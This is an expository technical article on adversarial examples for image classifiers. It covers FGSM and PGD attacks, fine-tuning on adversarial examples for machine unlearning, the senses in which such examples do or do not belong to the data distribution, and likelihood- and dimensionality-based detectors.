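# Whether adversarial examples lie on the natural data distribution, and how fine-tuning on them affects clean accuracy

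## Adversarial examples, clean accuracy and fine-tuning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a given machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual example, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labelled the original correctly now gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Attacks on learned classifiers predate modern image recognition. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could be used to defeat another, by learning which words to add to a junk email to get it through. Interest grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image could cause deep neural networks to misclassify it.

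Much of the work since then has treated adversarial examples as a security problem. Researchers also disagree about whether these altered images belong to the natural data distribution, the probability distribution that real photographs and their true labels come from. The answer may matter in practice because people train models on adversarial examples, which can change how well the models handle ordinary images.

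### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane, dog and ship. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 classifier takes 3,072 numbers as input.

It gets there by way of scores. The model computes a score $f_j$ for every class $j$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

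$$p_j = \frac{e^{f_j}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}$$

These are the model's label probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the largest one. Training adjusts the model's parameters (mostly its weights) to make the probability of the correct label large on the training images. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. The loss is zero when the correct label has probability one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it.

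Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. It can be very different from the same model's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's two leading classes tie. Cross it and the prediction changes. A small case makes this concrete, and Andrej Karpathy worked one through in his 2015 blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. His model has two classes, 0 and 1, and takes ten numbers as input. It multiplies each number by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results to get a score $s$, and the probability of class 1 is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The boundary is therefore at $s = 0$. For the input

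x = (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1)

and the weights

w = (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1)

the score is −3 and the probability of class 1 is about 5%. If class 0 is the correct label, the loss is only 0.05.

If every input with a positive weight goes up by 0.5 and every input with a negative weight goes down by 0.5, each change adds 0.5 to the score, and the ten together add 5. The score becomes 2, the probability of class 1 rises to 88%, and the loss on the correct label rises to 2.13. Any equal change larger than 0.3 in the same directions would also cross the boundary. Of the 1,024 ways to move ten inputs up or down by 0.5 each, only 11 push the score above zero, so random noise of the same size would nearly always fail to change the predicted class.

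Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the effect grows with the number of inputs. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, a change of at most $\epsilon$ per input can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and weights of ±1, a change of about 0.001 per input is enough to shift the score by 3. They argued that this near-linear behaviour, rather than unusual nonlinearity, is the main reason neural networks are so vulnerable to adversarial examples.

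### Attacks with a distance limit

For a model $F$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, an adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ such that $F(x') \neq y$ and the size of the perturbation $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. Two common measures of size are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is Euclidean distance. An $\ell_2$ limit allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Values of $\epsilon$ in the two norms are not comparable.

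The limit is meant to keep the change from altering the correct label. If the change is tiny, a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, so the attacker can reuse the label $y$ of $x$ for $x'$ without having a person check it. With a large limit, the label may no longer apply. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

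The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) compare finding $\delta$ with training a model. Training holds the data fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it. The same software computes the gradients for both.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does this in one move:

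1. Run $x$ through the model and compute the loss on the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its sign.

In symbols, $x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Karpathy's ten-number example is this attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$. For a linear model, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ limit. A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at $x$ may not predict the loss well some distance away, so a single step can fail, though it often works. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 99.2% on clean digits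 and 6.4% on digits altered with FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with a series of smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

1. Start at $x$, or at a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the step has gone beyond the limit, move back to the nearest point within it. This is the projection.
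5. Repeat for a set number of steps.

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection, which here just clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On the ten-number example, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and a start at $x$, the first step lifts the score from −3 to −1 and the second lifts it to 1, which is already across the boundary. A third step would move each input 0.6 from where it began, so the projection pulls it back to 0.5 and the score stops at 2. FGSM reached the same point in one go, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and that is where the extra steps pay off.

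For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with $\epsilon = 8$, on pixel values from 0 to 255. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and PGD became the usual choice.

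Both methods, as described, are untargeted. They increase the loss on the correct label without choosing which wrong class the model will predict. A targeted attack picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the loss on that class, so the sign of the step flips. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used a targeted attack to aim for the class with the lowest predicted probability, which produced more interesting mistakes, such as a dog classified as an airplane. Untargeted attacks tend to produce milder mistakes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a Siberian husky classified as an Alaskan malamute on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset with many similar classes. Anyone who trains on the wrong labels should know which kind of attack produced them, because it affects how similar those labels are to the correct ones.

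### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been trained, usually for a short time and at a low learning rate (the number that sets how far each update moves the parameters). The update rule is the same as before:

$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta_i \nabla_\theta L_{B_i}(\theta_i)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate and $B_i$ is the small batch of examples used at step $i$. What changes is the data.

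Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier performance caused by further training. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, described how a network trained on one task and then on a second may no longer be able to do the first. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) attributes this to the two tasks using the same weights. Training on the second task changes weights that the first depends on, and the new loss does not penalise the resulting loss of performance on the first.

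The harm can also reach inputs that look nothing like the new data. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) attributes much of it to ordinary training, which entangles features across the whole input space, so that an update meant for one region disturbs others. In experiments on one-dimensional regression and image regression, networks with more cleanly separated features forgot substantially less. Although each adversarial example lies within a short distance of its original image, training on it may still change the model's answers on images much further away.

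How much a model forgets depends on the size of the updates as well. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measure forgetting as the rise in loss on the old data distribution, and they prove an upper limit on that rise for a single step of gradient descent:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \leq C_1 \eta_i \sqrt{L_{B_i}} + C_2 \eta_i^2 L_{B_i}$$

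Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $L_{B_i}$ is the model's current loss on the new batch. Examples that the model predicts very poorly can therefore cause more forgetting per step than examples it already predicts well. The formula gives an upper bound, and actual forgetting may be far lower. In the paper's experiments on language models, teaching Qwen3-4B facts about fictional authors raised its accuracy on those facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 19.6 points. With a small learning rate, the MMLU score fell by only 3.2 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

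A fall in accuracy does not always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new ones that resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those facts again, and later declined slowly. This is a reason to track an image classifier's clean accuracy throughout fine-tuning, since a single measurement may catch a temporary drop and make it look like permanent loss.

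Fine-tuning on adversarial examples involves no second task in the usual sense, because the classes are the same and the images are almost the same. Catastrophic forgetting here means a sharp drop in clean accuracy.

### Two labels for one altered image

Training on an adversarial example $x'$ can use either the correct label $y$, which is the true class of the image from which the attacker made $x'$, or the wrong label $y'$ that the model predicts for $x'$. The two choices lead to different experiments, even though the pixels are identical.

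Using the correct label is the older practice. In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to asking for help with new points from a labeller who "copies labels from nearby points". Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels to make a model resist attack is called adversarial training. The model initially gets every example wrong by construction, and training is meant to correct these errors.

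*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) fine-tunes a model on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. The method is for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the model from scratch, and it aims to make the model less confident about those examples. The wrong labels match what the model already predicts for the adversarial examples, so fine-tuning strengthens its existing mistakes.

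In the ten-number example, the model gives class 1 a probability of 88% at the altered input. The loss there is 2.13 with the correct label, 0, and 0.13 with the wrong label, 1. The original input has a score of −3. One gradient step on the weights using the altered input and its correct label, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves that score to about −3.59, further from the boundary. A step with the wrong label makes a much smaller change in the opposite direction, to about −2.92, which is still on the correct side.

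That gap depends on how far the attack moves the input past the boundary. If the attacker stops just across it, the model gives the two classes almost equal probability, so the loss is close to 0.69 for either label. The example also covers only a single update to a two-class linear model. A deep network fine-tuned for many passes over thousands of images could behave quite differently.

There was good reason to expect fine-tuning on adversarial examples to harm the model. Earlier unlearning methods put wrong labels on ordinary training images, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe those methods as unstable and prone to catastrophic forgetting. Their explanation is that these images belong to the correct data distribution, and a model cannot be forced to fail on part of that distribution while keeping its test accuracy.

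A classifier keeps most of its clean accuracy when trained only on its own adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong classes it predicted for them. This is surprising because training only on mislabelled images should ruin a classifier.

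## Deciding which distribution is meant

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain this surprise by arguing that the adversarial examples, wrong labels included, belong to the "natural distribution learned by the trained model". This phrase is easy to misread as the much stronger claim that the altered images are still natural data, which may well be false. Saying that an adversarial example "belongs to the distribution" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own test.

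### Four meanings of membership

Under the natural data distribution, the probability of a pair, an input $x$ and a label $y$, splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how common the input is among real inputs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which labels are correct for it. A trained classifier has its own version of $p(y \mid x)$, the softmax probabilities, written $q(y \mid x)$ below, but no version of $p(x)$. Softmax probabilities add up to one for every input, whether a photograph or television static, so they do not show how common the input is.

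The four claims are:

- Natural appearance: a person who looks at the altered input $x'$ sees an ordinary example of its kind.
- Input probability: $x'$ has non-negligible probability under $p(x)$ or, in geometric terms, lies on the data manifold.
- True-label probability: the label attached to $x'$ is probable under the true $p(y \mid x')$.
- Model-label probability: the label attached to $x'$ is probable under the model-imposed distribution $q(y \mid x')$.

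An image's appearance and its probability as an input depend only on its pixels. The two label claims depend on the image and its label together, so changing only the label can change the answer.

The claims also differ in how hard they are to check. A person can judge appearance and usually supply the true label. Computing the model's label probability takes one run of the model. Input probability is hard to check because nobody has a formula for $p(x)$ over photographs.

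### A two-dimensional example

Inputs with two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, are enough to distinguish the four claims. Inputs of class +1 cluster around $x_1 = 1$ and inputs of class −1 around $x_1 = -1$. In both classes, $x_2$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The data therefore lie close to the line $x_2 = 0$, and $x_2$ carries no information about the class.

Suppose that training has produced a classifier with the score

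$$s = x_1 + 20x_2$$

which becomes a probability of class +1 by the same formula as in the ten-number example, with the boundary again at $s = 0$. The weight of 20 is a mistake, since $x_2$ is useless for telling the classes apart, but ordinary data hardly expose it. A typical $x_2$ of 0.01 shifts the score by only 0.2. At $x_1 = 1$ the classifier goes wrong only if $x_2$ falls below −0.05, five standard deviations out, which happens about three times in ten million. Clean accuracy is close to perfect.

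An attacker moves the input (1, 0) to (1, −0.06). The score drops from 1 to −0.2, the probability of class −1 rises from 0.27 to 0.55, and the prediction flips. The length of the move is 3% of the distance between the two classes. An $\ell_2$ attack with a limit of 0.06 would reach nearly the same point, because the gradient of the score is (1, 20) and the attack moves the input twenty times as far across the line as along it.

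A step of 0.06 stands in for a change too small for a person to notice, so the new point passes on appearance. But it is six standard deviations off the line. A normal density at $z$ standard deviations from the mean is $e^{-z^2/2}$ times its peak value, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ times for $z = 6$, so the point fails on input probability. Its true label is almost certainly still +1, because $x_2$ has no bearing on the class, but the model predicts −1.

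| Claim | (1, 0) labelled +1 | (1, 0) labelled −1 | (1, −0.06) labelled +1 | (1, −0.06) labelled −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural appearance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Input probability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| True-label probability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model-label probability | Yes (0.73) | No (0.27) | No (0.45) | Yes (0.55) |

The last column shows an adversarial example paired with the wrong label the model gives it. Both claims about the natural data distribution are false for this pair, but the claim about the model is true. The second column shows an ordinary input with the same wrong label, the kind of pair that older unlearning methods train on. The model predicts that label for the adversarial example but not for the ordinary input.

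A model's high confidence in a label is not evidence that the input is natural. After a longer step, to (1, −0.3), the score is −5, so the model gives the wrong class a probability of 99.3%, while the density has fallen by a factor of more than $10^{195}$.

The example also shows why an input can look natural and still be off the manifold. People notice the size of a change, but distance from the manifold also depends on the change's direction. These data vary by about 2 along the line and by about 0.01 across it, so a shift of 0.06 is small along the line but about six times the typical variation across it.

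### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when seen close up, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional natural data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025) gives a formal version. For data with $n$ coordinates there is a manifold $D$ of dimension $d \ll n$ such that

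$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^n \setminus N_\delta(D)} p(x)\,dx \approx 0$$

where $N_\delta(D)$ is the set of all points within a small distance $\delta$ of $D$. In the two-dimensional example, $D$ is the line $x_2 = 0$, and a $\delta$ of 0.03 leaves out about 0.3% of the data.

For images, the case for the hypothesis starts from two everyday facts, which *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) takes from an earlier textbook. Every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural, such as versions with different brightness or contrast. And pixels chosen at random almost never form a meaningful picture. So only certain directions lead from any given photograph to other photographs.

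Pope and colleagues also tried to count those directions. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it, and their method estimates it from the distances between neighbouring images. In data of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

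$$\hat{m}_k = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k = 3$ and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, as on an evenly filled line, the estimated dimension is 1.3. With distances of 1, 1.41 and 1.73, as in an evenly filled plane, it is 2.7. Three neighbours are too few for an accurate estimate, but the estimate doubles when the true dimension does. The method averages such estimates over many images.

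The estimate was between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on $k$, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, although each ImageNet image had 150,528 pixel values. Pope and colleagues checked the method on images that a generative network had made from ten freely varying numbers, and the estimates settled around ten.

If these figures are roughly right, a CIFAR-10 image has a few dozen directions that lead to other natural images and about 3,000 that lead away from them. An attack that follows the gradient with no constraint to stay on the manifold would then very likely leave it.

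### Where real images depart from the hypothesis

*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its results for data exactly on a manifold but notes that real images only concentrate near one. The difference affects the meaning of "input probability". *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) points out that if data concentrate on a low-dimensional manifold, the log density in pixel space is not well defined. If the spread in the two-dimensional example shrinks to zero, every altered point off the line has a density of exactly zero, however tiny the change. When the data have some spread, membership in the distribution is a matter of degree, and someone has to choose a cut-off. A point six standard deviations from the line is easy to classify, but a point two standard deviations away would not be.

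Researchers also disagree on the manifold's dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the same 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1. Six gave values between 8 and 13, one gave 15 and one gave 85. On photographs of a sculpted face, in which only the lighting and two aspects of the camera position varied, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26, though the expected value was 3. Pope and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure a given dataset resembles a sample from near a manifold. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) say the difficulty arises because the process that generates realistic data is unknown. They built test datasets by rotating, shifting and scaling simple images so that they could calculate the true geometry.

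*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence, from a 2023 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, that images of different classes lie on disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. If that holds for CIFAR-10, no continuous path of natural images connects dogs to ships, and an input just across the model's boundary between the two classes may lie on neither manifold.

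Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis is misnamed. A manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and cannot branch, and they argue that most real data break both rules. For example, three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. They say people usually mean that the data are low-dimensional, which is a separate property.

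Natural images may not even be low-dimensional. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) observes that the low-dimension hypothesis cannot hold for independent variables. Neighbouring pixels depend strongly on each other, but pixels at opposite corners of a photograph may be nearly independent.

A low $p(x)$ does not by itself mark an image as unnatural. The most direct evidence comes from Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to estimate the log probability of any image, using ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Two such networks, trained on halves of the data with no images in common, gave nearly the same probabilities to the same image, which suggests that the estimates reflect more than memorised training images. The probabilities covered a very wide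 range, with low values for densely textured images and high values for sparse ones.

Guth and colleagues also found that the number of dimensions around an image depends on its content and on the size of the neighbourhood considered. Some images had full-dimensional neighbourhoods of appreciable size. Near such an image, a small change in any direction leads to another plausible image, so there is no lower-dimensional manifold for an attack within that neighbourhood to leave. Other images had low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at scales finer than the gap between adjacent pixel values. The description "off the manifold" may therefore be true of one altered photograph and meaningless for another, even if both perturbations are the same size.

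### Natural-looking images off the manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, argue that the notion of being out-of-distribution "applies poorly to individual images", and ask whether an altered image is still on the manifold. They consider this extremely hard to decide for photographs. Different lenses distort images in different ways, and compression adds artefacts, so an odd pattern of pixels may be natural. Because the manifold of real photographs is unknown, the clearest evidence that appearance can mislead comes from artificial images.

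The researchers therefore created Squiggles, a dataset of 60-by-60-pixel drawings of curves. The task is to tell whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of hidden numbers, called latent variables. The researchers control this process completely, so they know which images it can produce and can calculate the true label of each one.

A ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, reached 98.75% accuracy after training on 66 million of these drawings. Kindermans and Staats then attacked it with PGD in pixel space, using an $\ell_2$ limit that kept the changes very hard to see, and accuracy fell to 12.86%. They could state with high confidence that nearly all of the successful adversarial examples were outside the manifold, despite these small changes.

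Kindermans and Staats also ran PGD on the latent variables, so the attack could only produce drawings that the program could have made. This is an on-manifold attack, which David Stutz and colleagues formally defined in 2019. Kindermans and Staats tried nine attack sizes and recalculated the true label each time, since moving along the manifold can turn a self-crossing curve into one that doesn't cross itself. The most effective size still left accuracy at 94.8%.

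The result may be less clear-cut for photographs. A program's drawings contain no camera noise, so their manifold is unusually thin and a small pixel change easily moves an image off it. When the researchers added random noise to the training images, which thickens the manifold, attacks in pixel space became much less effective. The experiment still shows that an image can look natural while lying off the manifold, as the altered drawings did.

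### The "natural distribution learned by the trained model"

The phrase from the unlearning paper refers to the probabilities a model assigns to labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write that a trained model "imposes a distribution" over all labels for any input, and they identify this distribution with the softmax outputs. They argue that an adversarial example belongs to this distribution because the wrong prediction follows directly from the model's learned parameters. They add that the imposed distribution is "not the correct distribution".

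Their procedure for building the examples guarantees membership:

1. Start with a small distance limit $\epsilon$.
2. Run 50 steps of PGD on the training image within that limit.
3. Record the class that the model predicts for the result.
4. If the prediction is still correct, double $\epsilon$ and attack again.
5. Otherwise, store the altered image with the predicted class as its label.

Every stored label is by definition the one the model gives the highest probability, so no stored pair can fail. This guarantees only that the label ranks first. Its probability must be at least 0.5 with two classes, but could be barely more than 0.1 with ten.

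Membership in this sense also places no restriction on the input, so random static qualifies if it is labeled with the class the model predicts. In the two-dimensional example, the point (50, −40) is far from the data, but its score is −750, so the model-imposed distribution gives it the label −1 with probability almost exactly one.

The paper's other uses of the phrase fit this reading. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples made on another, separately trained ResNet-18, and they write that these examples "do not all belong to the natural distribution of the model". The real $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ are the same whichever network someone trains, so membership that varies between networks must concern the network. In another experiment, they used a variant of FGSM, a weaker attack that usually had to move much further from the original image to succeed,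 and they still count the resulting examples as members of the natural distribution.

Some of the later wording is easier to misread. The abstract of *Not All Wrong is Bad* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025), the published version of the paper, refers to the "distribution imposed by the model on the input space". The abstract of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), shortens this to the "model-induced input distribution", which sounds like a distribution over images, although a softmax classifier does not define one. The thesis chapter on the method repeats the earlier definition in terms of label probabilities, so the claim has not changed.

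Model-imposed membership is easy to verify, but an example can easily lose it between the attack and fine-tuning. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers, or cropping and flipping the images as many training programs do automatically, can push an example back across a nearby decision boundary, so that its stored label no longer matches the model's prediction. Anyone repeating the experiment can catch this by running the original model on the images exactly as they will enter fine-tuning.

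## Checking whether ordinary adversarial examples fit the natural data

This section covers ordinary adversarial examples, which come from attacks such as FGSM and PGD that limit only the size of the change. Running the original model once shows whether such an example belongs to the model-imposed distribution, but there is no equally simple check for the natural data distribution. Researchers have instead estimated how probable altered images are, examined how their neighbours are arranged, built detectors to tell them from clean images, and compared the direction of the change with an estimated manifold.

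### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model trained on real images can stand in for the unknown $p(x)$. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the values before it, row by row. The product of these predictions is a probability for the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, with no information about any classifier or attack, and tested a new image $x'$ as follows:

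1. Compute the model's probability for each of the $N$ training images and for $x'$.
2. Count the training images that are no more probable than $x'$. Call this number $T$.
3. Report the p-value $(T+1)/(N+1)$.

If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more probable than $x'$, the p-value is 1%. The p-values of natural images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the clean test images were spread almost evenly.

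Song and colleagues then attacked a ResNet with 92% clean accuracy, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. This systematically lowered the images' likelihoods. The test worked best on FGSM and an iterative version of it. It worked less well on two attacks that search for the smallest sufficient change, though the p-values for those two were still clearly unevenly distributed. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions and fool classifiers mainly for this reason.

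The paper's data cast doubt on that explanation. The researchers measured an image's improbability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits used to encode one pixel value with the model. Clean test images averaged 3.0, and 175 of 10,000 exceeded 4.5. After the researchers added random noise of up to 8 per pixel, 9,874 exceeded 4.5. An image at 4.5 is $2^{4608}$ times less probable under the model than one at 3.0, yet the ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly.

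Song and colleagues reply that the data doesn't require a classifier to handle noise. They describe a classifier that guesses at random whenever an image exceeds 4.5 bits. It would classify about 90.6% of clean images correctly but only 11.0% of noisy ones. Such a classifier is possible, but the ResNet they attacked behaved differently, so low probability alone doesn't explain its failure on adversarial examples.

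The test can also fail in the opposite direction, by accepting images from outside the data distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10. It assigned higher probability to photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data, than to CIFAR-10 test images (2.39 versus 3.46 bits per dimension, where lower means more probable). They found the same reversal with a PixelCNN. House numbers would therefore tend to pass Song and colleagues' test, which rejects only images with unusually low probability.

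*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes this as a tendency of generative models to give higher likelihood to simpler images. More generally, high density is a poor sign that an input belongs to a distribution. If an input consists of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every draw lies about 55 units from that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the model's data, so that a likelihood can be suspiciously high as well as low.

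The bias toward simple images also complicates the result for adversarial examples, because a noisy perturbation makes an image less simple and so would lower its likelihood whether or not it fooled a classifier. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector when out-of-distribution inputs are spread uniformly. Adversarial examples don't meet this condition, since each one is very close to a real image.

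More recent work uses diffusion models, which learn the score, the gradient of the log probability. In the two-dimensional example, the score across the line has size $|x_2|/0.01^2$, which is 100 at a typical distance of 0.01 from the line and 600 at the adversarial point. Yoon and colleagues found in 2021 that the length of the score separates adversarial from clean images. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) builds on this finding and also uses the score to decide how to clean up an image before classification.

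PixelDefend was also designed mainly to clean up images. It replaced each image with a more probable one nearby, and Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under their strongest attack with changes of up to 8 per pixel. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, built an attack against PixelDefend itself and cut its accuracy to 9%. This result does not overturn the likelihood measurements, because an image can fool both the purifier and the classifier and still be improbable.

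### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two images can have equally crowded neighbourhoods but very different arrangements of neighbours. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures this arrangement by calculating each input's local intrinsic dimensionality from the distances to its nearest clean examples. The formula is nearly the same as the one Pope and colleagues averaged over whole datasets.

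The neighbours of an image on a manifold should spread along it in a few directions. An image just off the manifold may have neighbours from several manifolds, which together span more directions. In the paper's illustration, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same local density, but their estimated local dimensions are 1.53 and 4.36, respectively.

The procedure for building a detector was:

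1. Take a batch of 100 clean images and make an adversarial and a randomly noisy copy of each, with changes of equal size.
2. Record the activations, the numbers that a layer of the classifier outputs, for every image at every layer.
3. At each layer, estimate the dimensionality around each image from its nearest neighbours among the clean images (20 of them for CIFAR-10).
4. Train a simple classifier on these estimates to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones.

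Ma and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random non-adversarial one, so guessing scores 50%. On CIFAR-10, their detector scored 82% against a one-step attack and 99% against a strong optimisation-based attack. A detector using density alone scored 65% and 91% against the same attacks.

However, the adversarial images became distinguishable only in the last eight of the 26 layers, counting the input pixels as a layer, and the pixels gave no useful signal. The method therefore measures how the classifier arranges images internally. In that arrangement, an image that the attacker has pushed towards another class may well have neighbours from several classes, and this could be true even of a perfectly natural image.

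Ma and colleagues also tried attacks that lowered the dimensionality estimate while fooling the classifier. On CIFAR-10, these failed at least 95.7% of the time. In the same year, Athalye and colleagues got past the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples, in which the attack pushes the wrong class's score well above the others. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, then retrained the detector on the same attack and confidence setting they tested it on. It caught 89% of CIFAR-10 adversarial examples at the lowest confidence and 43% at a medium setting. When trained on a mixture of settings, it caught less than 45% at every setting.

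Lu and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made on a different network. Many of the CIFAR-10 examples did not fool the target classifier, so a low detection rate there means little. The MNIST results are more informative. The classifier correctly labelled under 2% of the most confident examples from one attack, and the detector caught only 31%.

These failures make it hard to interpret the estimate as a distance from natural data. In these tests, adversarial images that the model misclassified more confidently were often harder to detect. They should have been easier to detect, because a more confident mistake usually needs a larger change, which should take the image further from the manifold.

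### What detectors can establish

Detection research now often compares whole groups of images. In *USAD* (2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues treat detection as a two-sample test, which asks whether a batch of incoming images follows the same distribution as a set of clean ones:

1. Compute a statistic that measures the difference between the two sets.
2. Pool the images, split them at random many times, and recompute the statistic for each split.
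3. Raise an alarm if the real difference exceeds, say, 95% of the random ones.

The random splits fix the false-alarm rate, here 5%. Earlier tests of this kind mostly compared average features and needed large batches. Zhou and colleagues found that one such test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own test also compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise. It detected essentially every batch of ten when each pixel could change by at most 4 out of 255, and it remained effective against an attack they designed to evade it.

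This is strong evidence that adversarial examples differ from clean images as a group, but it doesn't show that any individual example is unnatural. A batch of only dog photographs doesn't follow the CIFAR-10 distribution either, even though each photograph belongs to it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts in the data can trigger a detection. The features they use also come from the classifier under attack.

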